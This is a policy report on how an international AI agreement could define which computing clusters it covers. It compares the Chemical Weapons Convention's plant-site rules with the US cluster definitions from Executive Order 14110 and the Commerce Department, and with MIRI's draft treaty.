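# Defining which AI computing clusters a treaty covers

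## Computing clusters and why a treaty has to define them

A computing cluster is a set of computers that share a fast network and can therefore work together on one job. Developers train the largest AI models on clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized processors. These processors are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and nobody trains a leading model without a great many of them, so many proposals for international control of AI begin with the machines. Under such an agreement a state might have to declare its large clusters to a treaty body, or let inspectors in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further: their draft treaty would have states move every cluster above a set size into monitored facilities. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research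 Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that wants the development of superhuman AI halted.)

Duties like these fall on a "facility", so the treaty's drafters have to define what counts as one facility. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar task with the term "plant site", as did the US government in 2023, when an executive order set a reporting threshold for computing clusters. A single AI facility is hard to define partly because the hardware is organized in layers.

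### From chip to cloud region

The basic unit of a computing cluster is the AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, widely used in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia says its current chip, Rubin, can perform 4,000 trillion. Because chip generations differ this much, the number of chips in a machine is a poor measure of its capacity. Analysts instead use H100-equivalents, dividing the machine's capacity by that of one H100. A Rubin chip is about four H100-equivalents.

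The conversion matters for large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest AI system in the world in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, a capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second and a power need of about 300 megawatts. A site with 40,000 Rubin chips reaches four-fifths of that capacity on a third of the power.

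How many H100s a chip equals depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers and the speed-up differs from chip to chip. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit rates. *AI Chip Users* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, bases its counts on 8-bit rates. By that measure, one Rubin equals nearly nine H100s.

A node is a single server containing several AI chips, some ordinary processors and network cards. In the H100 generation, a node usually had eight AI chips. Nodes slide into a steel cabinet called a rack, which until recently did little more than hold them. In Nvidia's current design, the 72 AI chips in a rack share links so fast that software can treat them much like one very large processor.

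A cluster is a set of nodes on a common network, and it can be as small as two nodes or as large as all of Colossus. The data center is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes.

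A campus is a group of data centers on one site or on adjoining land. The largest that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. Epoch calls each such site a "data center", however many buildings stand on it, and terms are used loosely throughout the field. A cloud region, the next level up, is a provider's group of data centers in one metropolitan area, which customers rent as a single location. Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, for example, spread over several campuses and together exceed a gigawatt, about half of it for AI, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness.

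### Why training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in a long series of small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate corrections (called gradients) for every parameter, and apply the average of those corrections.

A large model does not fit on one chip. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, and even a Rubin chip has only 288 gigabytes of memory. So each copy of the model is split across a group of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Many such groups process different pieces of text in parallel, and in the standard training method they must average their corrections to the model before the next step can begin.

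Scher and Thiergart calculated how much bandwidth each group of chips needed to train Llama. Each group had 128 H100s, and a step took about 6.2 seconds. In that time, every group had to send a full set of corrections, 810 gigabytes, and receive another. That is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, or roughly 1,050 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). They estimate that a group that only answers users' questions needs 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less, because text takes up so little data. If each exchange of corrections took a minute, the whole training run would last about ten times as long.

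These figures assume the plain method, but engineers can also compress the corrections or exchange them less often. How much these techniques can reduce network traffic matters a great deal for a treaty, because it determines how far apart the machines can be. For ordinary large-scale training, though, chips without a fast network are of little use.

Some links need to be faster than others. Chips that share one copy of the model exchange the most data, so hardware makers give them the fastest links. Each chip in a current Nvidia rack has 24,000 Gbit/s of bandwidth to the other chips in the rack and 3,600 Gbit/s, or 15% as much, to everything outside it. In the previous generation's rack, the GB300, the network link was 800 Gbit/s per chip.

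Links between racks run through switches and, over longer distances, optical fiber. The same kind of equipment can extend into the next hall or building, so speed need not drop at a building's wall as it does at the edge of a rack. The connection between groups of chips can also be much slower than the connections within them. In the Llama example, 128 chips share 1,050 Gbit/s, an average of about 8 Gbit/s per chip.

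### The size of a run and the speed of a machine

Proposals use two units with similar names. FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total arithmetic in a training run, and FLOP/s measures how fast a machine performs it, so the two are related in the same way as distance and speed.

To get from one to the other, take the site with 40,000 Rubin chips. Its peak capacity, the most its chips could do in theory, is

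40,000 × 4 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. Companies rarely publish the figure, but Scher and Thiergart take 40% as an example for training. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

1.6 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Half the chips would reach the same total in 180 days. Limiting the computation used in a training run therefore does not limit the size of the cluster, and treaty drafters tend to want to limit both. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak performance, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The 40,000-chip site would pass the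 upper threshold in less than four and a half hours.

Only the rate, measured in FLOP/s, is useful for defining a facility, because a cluster has that rate from the day it is switched on, whatever job it runs. A FLOP total belongs to a particular run, so it doesn't exist until that run is planned or under way.

### Four ways to count the same machines

A treaty that sets a threshold in FLOP/s also has to define which chips to count together when applying it.

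Researchers who only want to compile statistics already define a cluster in different ways. Pilz and colleagues considered four boundaries for a single "AI supercomputer": the building, the campus, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and no distance limit, so that any system able to train a large model counts as one. They chose the campus, partly because public reports almost never describe the networks that the last option depends on. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings (usually less than 10 kilometers apart) that share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat chips in many different places as one cluster as long as a single entity controls them, and admit that this usage is unconventional.

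Differences in how a cluster is defined matter more in a treaty than in a dataset, because they determine who has duties. For example, an agreement might cover any facility with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a site might have four buildings, A to D, with 6,000 each. One company owns A and B, a second owns C, and a third owns D. Fast fiber links A, B and C, while D has an ordinary, slower connection. A developer rents all four buildings to train a single model, with D sending its model updates less often than the others.

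| Machines grouped by | Facilities on the site | H100-equivalents under treaty duties |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 (6,000 each) | 0 |
| Owner | 3 (12,000, 6,000 and 6,000) | 12,000 |
| Network | 2 (18,000 and 6,000) | 18,000 |
| Job | 1 (24,000) | 24,000 |

Every row describes the same chips on the same day. The last row, which counts by job, can also change while the hardware stays the same. If the developer leaves next month and four unrelated customers move in, one per building, the count goes from one facility to four and the duties no longer apply.

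The case is invented, but its features are common. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so for two of the leading developers the owner and the user are usually different firms. Google and Meta have sites across the street from each other in New Albany, Ohio. A site's operator can also run many jobs at once or divide the site among users, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

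A treaty on AI training is presumably about the job, or at least the jobs that a set of machines could do together, but the job is the hardest of the four in the table to observe from outside. Anyone with a satellite photograph can count buildings, and company records often show who owns them. An inspector probably has to go inside or see the plans to learn how the network runs. Learning what the chips are computing requires still more access, to things that developers guard closely.

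### Covering too much or too little

Baker and colleagues describe the ideal threshold as one that covers "all compute that would enable serious violations while excluding all the rest". A definition can be too narrow or too broad to meet that standard.

It can cover thousands of harmless sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a rule that would make states report every data center above 5 megawatts. It would catch hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of them without any AI chips, and some of them home to governments' classified networks, where inspectors would be least welcome. (They cite an estimate from 2024 that more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI. The share has probably fallen since.)

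A low threshold for computing capacity has a similar effect, even if it counts only AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Four Rubin chips now reach that threshold. A much lower one would begin to cover home computers, since Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s.

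A treaty's definition of a cluster can miss the sites that matter. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100s. If those chips had to be in one place, inspectors could check only very large sites, which are hard to hide. But a state that wanted to cheat might spread the chips over 20 data centers of 5,000 each and connect them for a single run, an example Scher and Thiergart also use. Each building would need only about 6 megawatts, too little to stand out. A treaty that applied a threshold of, say, 50,000 H100-equivalents to each building separately would cover none of them. Scher and Thiergart expect such a run to be feasible at a price a determined government would pay, and suggest that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter one. That is more a judgment about where the technology is heading than a result demonstrated at this scale.

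Avoiding one error can cause the other. If drafters lower the threshold so that each of the 20 sites counts by itself, the treaty will also cover every unconnected cluster of 5,000 chips in the world. A rule that counted the 20 sites as one facility would let drafters keep the threshold at 50,000 chips and leave the unconnected clusters out.

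## How the Chemical Weapons Convention draws the boundary of a declared site

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to decide which buildings to count together, because a company can make 40 tonnes of a chemical in one building or split the work among three. The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Every year, states therefore declare the factories that handle such chemicals, and inspectors from the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit some of them.

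The Chemical Weapons Convention sets stricter or looser rules for a chemical depending on which of three lists, called schedules, it is on. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful use and have their own set of rules. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry handles Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. The rules for Schedules 2 and 3 are the closest precedent for AI because they apply to ordinary commercial sites that mostly do nothing wrong.

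### Unit, plant and plant site

The Convention defines three nested terms for industrial facilities in Part I, paragraph 6 of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. The smallest is the unit, the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical, such as a reactor with its vessels. A plant is a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building" that holds one or more units and whatever serves them directly, such as a control laboratory. A plant site is "the local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control, together with shared infrastructure such as utilities, repair shops and warehouses.

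The treaty does not define "local integration" or "operational control". In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects companies' declarations. In its bulletin *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the Bureau takes local integration to mean that the plants stand on one contiguous piece of land. If a plant trucks drums of a chemical to another plant across town, the second plant is not part of the site, even if the same company owns both.

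The Bureau considers operational control the most important element. The operator is probably whoever is responsible for the plants' budget, profits and production plan. To find the operator, a company starts at the plant that handles the listed chemical and moves up its organization chart to the first level with all of these responsibilities. A plant supervisor is usually too low. The plant site includes the starting plant and every other plant on the land that reports to the same level, even plants that never handle a listed chemical. On a large complex, the right level may be a business division, so two divisions of one company can be two plant sites.

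Common infrastructure follows a looser rule. A central laboratory or a waste treatment works belongs to the plant site if it supports any of the plants there, even if the plants' operator does not control it. Whether something counts as part of the plant or only as part of the site matters because inspectors have different rights in each. In a declared Schedule 2 or 3 plant, they can go anywhere. Elsewhere on the site, according to the Bureau, their access is limited and serves to clear up a specific ambiguity. A company that carelessly lists its central warehouse as part of the plant opens the warehouse to the more intrusive kind of inspection. (British officials are more accommodating. In the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for inspected firms, they ask companies to open whatever areas the inspectors want to see, confidentiality permitting.)

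Companies still get the terms wrong. In a building with several reactors, they often declare only the reactor that makes the listed chemical, when the Bureau would count the whole building as the plant. Confusion over how many plants to declare is one of the most common errors among makers of unlisted organic chemicals. A new wing is part of the old plant if the two are fully integrated, but it may be a separate plant if they only share a wall or have different crews and foremen. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), which is guidance and does not bind states, acknowledges that plants and units can be hard to tell apart in practice and allows one plant to consist of several integrated buildings.

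### Which tonnages count

A state must declare a plant site if it comprises "one or more plants" that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical. For Schedule 3, the threshold is 30 tonnes produced in a year. For Schedule 2, it is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and processing or consuming the chemical counts as well as producing it. The most natural reading is that the threshold applies to each plant separately, and that the state must declare the whole site if any one plant exceeds it.

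The OPCW gives a worked example. A plant processes a Schedule 2 chemical that has a threshold of 1 tonne, and in one year it handles 5.24 tonnes. A pilot plant on the same site processes another 139 kilograms for a development program. The pilot plant would never have triggered a declaration by itself. But since the main plant is over the threshold, the state declares the total for the site:

5.24 + 0.139 = 5.379 tonnes, or 5.38 after rounding.

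The declaration must give details of equipment and capacity only for the main plant. So the plant triggers the duty to declare, and the declared quantities are for the site.

British officials add up the output of the plants on a site before comparing it with the declaration threshold. In the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025), three plants on one site make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of the same chemical. Each is below the 30-tonne threshold, but together they make 40 tonnes, so the company has to declare all three. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) has a similar example, with plants making 50, 30 and 45 kilograms against a threshold of 100. None of the plants in either example would have to be declared if each were tested separately.

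The treaty's wording seems to favor testing each plant separately against the threshold. It has two adjacent rules for unlisted organic chemicals. The first sets a total of 200 tonnes for the plant site, and the second covers sites with "one or more plants" that made more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Under the second rule, the OPCW counts only plants that individually passed 30 tonnes. The drafters evidently could write a site total when they wanted one, as they did in the first rule. The handbook is not quite consistent, though, because a footnote on anticipated Schedule 2 activities applies the thresholds to the plant site. The British method also has a practical advantage, because a company gains nothing by spreading production over several small plants on the same land.

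A treaty on AI clusters would have to be clearer about this, because testing each building separately can leave a large campus with nothing to declare, as in the earlier example of four buildings.

The Convention also requires each state to report national totals for every Schedule 2 chemical, which don't depend on where site boundaries are drawn. The OPCW applies the thresholds for these totals to the whole country. If twenty workshops each made 90 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold, the state would have no plant sites to declare but would still report 1.8 tonnes. The totals reveal production but not its location, because they don't identify companies.

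Routine inspections start at higher amounts than declarations do. The UK government lists the inspection thresholds as 10 tonnes for Schedule 2 chemicals with a 1-tonne declaration threshold and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. The site in the OPCW's example, with 5.38 tonnes, would file a declaration every year and receive no routine inspections. An AI treaty could similarly require declarations for many clusters and inspect only the largest, which would make a low declaration threshold easier to accept.

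### Nameplate and design capacity

These thresholds are based on a plant's past activity or the activity it expects next year. The state separately reports a declared plant's production capacity for each Schedule 2 chemical it makes. Article II(10) of the Convention defines this capacity as the amount the plant could manufacture in a year with the process it uses or, if the process is not yet running, the one planned.

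The state reports the plant's nameplate capacity, which is the output the plant has demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions optimized for quantity. If no such figure exists, the state reports the design capacity, which engineers calculate from theory. The state indicates on the form which figure it used.

Many plants make different products at different times of the year. For these, the OPCW calculates capacity as if the plant made only the listed chemical all year, and the UK government makes no allowance for downtime. Suppose a plant makes a Schedule 2 chemical for three months at its full rate of 2 tonnes a month, then makes something harmless for the rest of the year. Its capacity is 24 tonnes a year, although it produced only 6.

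The rule for multipurpose plants suits computing well. A cluster may train a model for a few weeks and answer users' questions for the rest of the year, and the Convention's method would count it as if it trained all year. The preference for test results is harder to apply to computing. Most AI proposals use peak capacity, which is a theoretical figure and so corresponds to design capacity. The equivalent of nameplate capacity would be the speed the whole cluster reached in a test. The choice of figure matters little under the Convention, because capacity does not decide whether a plant is covered. If an AI treaty used tested capacity to decide coverage, a state could keep a cluster below the threshold by running the test badly.

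### The declared perimeter

Once a state has decided what its plant site includes, the line around the site is called the "declared perimeter". The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines this as the external boundary of the declared facility. It sets no minimum distance and does not mention a fence. The Bureau points out that the perimeter may enclose only part of the area inside a company's fence. When inspectors arrive, the UK government expects the company to have maps showing the perimeter and proof of who owns and operates the site, such as company registrations, leases or a telephone bill.

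Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, one state can ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another, declared or not. The requesting state draws a perimeter on a map or specifies it with coordinates. The inspected state can propose an alternative and then negotiate a final perimeter with the inspection team. A state therefore cannot rely on drawing a declared site's boundary too tightly to keep inspectors out of the building next door.

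According to the UK government, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have held practice exercises. In routine inspections, inspectors start from the boundary the state has declared, so a mistake in the definition is not easy to correct later.

### Several firms behind one fence

In a chemical park, several companies or business units share a fence and often a power supply and waste treatment. The Bureau divides such a complex by operational control, so a tenant is not part of its neighbor's plant site. A unit that sells its output to a neighbor under contract is also separate, even if the same corporation owns both. The test is whether a higher authority directs the unit's production or the neighbor buys its output as an equal.

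In the Bureau's example, an invented firm called Happy Family Chemicals has a large complex in the town of Springfield. If its Global Agrochemicals division handles the listed chemical, that division is the plant site, and a declaration in the name of the whole complex would be wrong. A company that treats one business group as a plant site also has to be consistent, and should not draw the next site on the same complex around a smaller or larger part of the organization.

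The Bureau warns that a company would find it hard to justify dividing a complex with four business groups into 20 plant sites, and that all 20 might then be open to separate inspections. A company on a shared complex should also be ready to show inspectors around the whole complex, including the shared utilities and laboratories.

On the OPCW's forms, a state names the operator of each Schedule 3 plant and the operator of the plant site, which should normally be the same. If they differ, the state has to explain why it did not declare the plant as part of a separate site. The UK government's own forms allow for plants run by a subcontractor or subsidiary. Presumably a plant run by a contractor on the site operator's behalf can be part of the site, but one run by an independent neighbor cannot.

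This approach can give odd results because they depend on who operates the plants. Suppose three independent firms in one park each make 20 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical. The park produces 60 tonnes but contains no plant site to declare, even by the British method, which adds up production only within one operator's site. If one firm bought the other two and ran all three plants, the same equipment would become declarable by that method.

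### The same terms in a data center

The three levels have rough counterparts in computing.

| Convention term | In a chemical works | Nearest match in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A reactor with its vessels | A pod, meaning a block of racks that engineers install and connect as one |
| Plant | A building with several reactors | A data center building, or a cluster |
| Plant site | One operator's plants on adjoining land, with shared utilities | A campus, with its electrical substation and cooling |

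The most useful feature to borrow may be that each level has a different role. A cluster could trigger the duty to declare, and the state could then declare the whole campus. With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a state would declare 12,500 for a campus with a cluster of 12,000 and a separate test cluster of 500. Inspectors might have free access to the main cluster's building and limited access to the rest, including the substation, where they could compare the power supply with the declared number of chips. The campus map would show a building full of unrelated customers' machines, but inspectors would need a specific reason to enter it.

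The middle row of the table is less exact, because a plant could correspond to a building or to a cluster, and a cluster can fill two buildings or share one with other clusters. The OPCW helps a little by allowing a plant to consist of several integrated buildings. But an inspector at a chemical works can see the pipes that integrate the buildings, while two data centers may have the same kind of fiber between them whether they train one model together or only exchange backups.

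The site with four buildings from the previous section shows what goes wrong if drafters copy the definition of a plant site unchanged. If each owner operates its own buildings, the result is the same as in the count by owner: the treaty covers only A and B, and C drops out despite its fast link to them. (If the developer that rents all four counted as the operator, the treaty would cover the whole site, so much depends on how it treats cloud tenants.)

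A site's total also means something different for chips than for chemicals. Two unconnected plants can make 40 tonnes of a chemical between them, and someone can combine their output later. Computing speed can't be stored and combined in this way, so two clusters without a fast connection do not add up to one large machine for ordinary training. A total for chips is therefore misleading without a test of whether the clusters are connected, which the Convention did not need for chemical plants.

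The biggest difference is how quickly the work can move. A chemical reaction takes place in particular vessels. Even in a plant built to make several products, switching products can mean rearranging the equipment and piping, according to *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. Moving a chemical elsewhere takes a pipe or a truck and generates invoices and delivery notes. Inspectors use these records. According to the UK government, they add up a site's purchases, production, consumption, sales and losses over a year or more and check that the amounts balance.

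A software command can switch a cluster to a different job. The link in the earlier Llama example could carry all of the model's parameters to another building in about six seconds. The full state of a training run is several times larger and might take a minute. Afterward, nothing is missing from the first building, and its machines look the same. Operators keep logs, but they can alter them, and inspectors have no material to weigh as a check on them. The Convention's timetable is also designed for slower changes. A state gives five days' notice of an activity it had not included in its annual plans, and a training run could pass through several sites in that time.

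Distance is a poor guide to the boundary of an AI site for the same reason. The Bureau's rule about the plant across town works for chemicals because plants that operate as one system are usually close together and connected by pipes. But two data centers on opposite sides of a town, linked by fast fiber, can be more closely integrated than two halls on one campus that serve different customers. A treaty that kept "local integration" as its test would treat the two data centers as separate sites, and could treat the two halls as one site if the same company ran both.

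## The wordings proposed so far

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no test for network links, so anyone defining an AI cluster has to write a new one. The Biden administration included one in its 2023 executive order, and the US Commerce Department proposed a revised version a year later. MIRI's draft treaty contains a third, much broader definition. All three set a minimum computing capacity and specify which chips count toward it. The American texts count only chips that meet every condition, while MIRI's draft counts chips that meet any one of several. MIRI's draft also sets the capacity that triggers a duty about 6,000 times lower than the American texts do.

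### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to include each cluster's location and total computing power. The Secretary also had to write a technical definition of these clusters and update it regularly. Until then a temporary definition applied, in section 4.2(b)(ii) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It covered any cluster with a set of machines that

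- are "physically co-located in a single datacenter",
- are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and
- have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The machines have to meet all three conditions. "Transitively connected" means that two machines count together if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct link. The word matters because nodes in a large cluster connect to switches and almost never directly to each other. The capacity figure corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit rates, roughly half of what Colossus had in March 2025. (Read literally, the capacity has to be exactly 10^20. Presumably everyone took this to mean "at least", and Commerce later wrote "greater than".)

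The order does not define "datacenter". If the word means a building, a company could put 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring buildings, connect them with fast fiber, and have nothing to report. If it means a campus, the company would have to report a cluster of 120,000.

The three conditions appear again in section 4.2(c), where a gap in them would matter more. In that section, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the three conditions. A foreign customer who split such a run between the two halls would arguably go unreported, because neither hall reaches 10^20. An American developer who did the same would at least have had to report the model,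 because the order's general rule for models had no cluster test.

### The Commerce Department's revision

The job of writing a lasting definition went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations. In January 2024 the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing large models. On September 11 it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that redefined a reportable cluster. The rule no longer required the machines to be in a single data center, and it raised the speed that the links between them had to exceed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The capacity threshold stayed at 10^20 operations per second, but the Bureau added two instructions for calculating capacity.

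One instruction was to leave out sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise a rate with sparsity that is twice the ordinary one. The other was to count the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, the basic step of AI arithmetic, as two operations (a multiplication and an addition), in line with industry practice. Under the executive order, an operator who used the sparse rate and counted two operations could have calculated four times the capacity of one who did neither, for the same hardware. The Bureau still didn't specify a number format, which can change the result by another factor of two or more.

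The Bureau gave no reason for dropping co-location or for raising the link speed. It may have wanted to include clusters that fill several buildings and to exclude data centers whose networks are too slow for large training runs. It is unclear how far apart the buildings can be. In its request for comments, the Bureau describes machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the phrase in the rule's text is "data center networking". A fiber line between two cities is networking, but lawyers could dispute whether it is data center networking.

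The order applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, while the proposed rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, and planned no others, might have concluded that it had nothing to report. The Bureau's explanation of the rule, however, suggests that it meant to include existing clusters.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds for models and clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It put the total work of reporting at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

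The legal authority for the proposed rule came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the military. The Bureau said it wanted to know how many companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, partly so that the government could decide whether to stimulate more development. The rule would not have limited what a company could do with a cluster after reporting it.

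### What happened to the American texts

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148. The proposed rule lost its mandate but kept part of its legal basis, because the Bureau had also relied directly on the Defense Production Act. The Bureau's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone intended to finish it, because the agenda was full of older entries and the new administration had no obvious interest in a reporting duty it had just abolished. No final version seems to have followed.

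No government appears to have published a replacement definition in 2026. The closest thing was a draft US regulation that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the end user requested. Adding up chips by customer differs from all the cluster definitions because it doesn't depend on where the chips are or how they connect. It suits export controls because officials see the order for the chips before they see the building that will house them.

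### MIRI's covered chip cluster

MIRI's draft treaty has an online version and a longer one in the paper by Scher and colleagues. Both use the term "covered chip cluster". In the online version, *Article II* applies it to any set of AI chips or "networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are physically co-located,
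- the bandwidth between their nodes adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The 25 Gbit/s threshold is a total across all the nodes, so it is even easier to exceed than the comparison with 100 or 300 suggests. Scher and colleagues set it above the speed of internet connections outside data centers so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident.

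The online version counts an H100 as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts the line at

16 × 990 = 15,840 trillion operations per second.

It also gives the limit as a Total Processing Performance of 253,440, which is the same number multiplied by 16 bits. Like the Commerce rule, the formula leaves out sparsity and counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations.

*Article II* lists examples of covered clusters, including one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, and "every supercomputer". Two of those servers would not be covered, because together they have exactly 16 H100s and the definition requires more than 16.

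The definition covers "any set of AI chips *or* networked cluster" above the limit, which someone could read to include any 17 H100s in the world, even unrelated ones. That is broader than the drafters can have intended, and it would make the conditions for a networked cluster pointless. Other parts of the draft rule this reading out. Article V lets smaller groups of chips stay unmonitored as long as nobody combines or connects them into a covered cluster, which assumes that separate groups don't already form one. Still, a final treaty should probably delete the words "set of AI chips or".

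In April 2026 MIRI added a test for memory. Under the new wording, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The purpose is to make it harder to train a large model in secret on many small groups of chips, each below the limit. The latest version of the paper by Scher and colleagues includes the change. (It also counts an H100 as 989 trillion operations per second instead of 990, which makes no practical difference.)

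The memory test mostly affects chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. One version of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as the H100 but only about a third of the speed. It takes 51 of these chips to exceed the capacity limit but only 17 to exceed the memory limit. The new test changes nothing for Nvidia's current Rubin chips, since four of them already exceed the capacity limit with only 1,152 gigabytes of memory between them.

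A covered cluster would carry much heavier duties than reporting. Each state would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into facilities it declares to the treaty body. It would have to file a register of the chips and their connections, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until the treaty body certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

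Inspectors would visit these facilities, but *Article II* contains no definition of a facility, so the draft leaves open where its perimeter runs.

### Three clusters under three texts

Three invented clusters show how much depends on the words "and" and "or".

The first consists of two buildings half a mile apart, with 60,000 H100s in each. Every link in the network, including the fiber between the buildings, runs at 400 Gbit/s. The total capacity is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second.

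The second has the same number of H100s in a single building. It is used mainly to answer users' questions, so the owner spent less on the network and gave each eight-chip node one 200 Gbit/s connection.

The third belongs to volunteers in three cities, who each own a server with eight H100s. They are training a small model together over ordinary 1 Gbit/s internet connections.

| Cluster | Executive order | Commerce rule | MIRI draft |
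|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings, 120,000 H100s, 400 Gbit/s | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| One building, 120,000 H100s, 200 Gbit/s | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Three cities, 24 H100s, 1 Gbit/s | Not covered | Not covered | Covered during joint work |

If "datacenter" means a building, the order does not cover the two buildings, because neither reaches 10^20 by itself. The Commerce rule covers them if the fiber between them counts as data center networking. It does not cover the single building, because no link there is faster than 300 Gbit/s and so the largest qualifying set of machines is one node. Commerce removed one condition and tightened another, so each text covers a very large cluster that the other leaves out.

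When a definition joins its conditions with "and", an operator can escape it by failing any one of them. How much this matters depends on how hard the conditions are to fail. Slowing the network down is a serious handicap for anyone who wants to train a large model. Putting half of the chips in a second building is a much smaller one, and companies often do it anyway for lack of space or power. Co-location was therefore the weakest of the order's conditions, and Commerce was probably right to drop it.

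An operator can avoid MIRI's definition only by meeting none of its conditions. The volunteers' three servers are in different cities, and their connections total far less than 25 Gbit/s, but the servers count as a covered cluster because they are working together. To comply, the volunteers would have to stop running them together or move them to a declared facility. If they stopped, the servers would no longer be a covered cluster, even though the hardware hadn't changed. An inspector who arrived the next day would find three unconnected servers, each within the limit.

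Joining conditions with "or" also creates false positives. Suppose five small companies rent space in the same building and each keeps four H100s there. The building would hold a covered cluster because it contains 20 co-located H100s, even though none of the companies can access the others' machines. A warehouse with 17 new H100s still in their boxes would count as well. MIRI might accept both results, since someone could connect the chips in an afternoon and the draft treaty aims to track nearly all AI chips. Both would be hard to justify in a treaty with narrower aims.

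### Why MIRI draws the line at 16 chips

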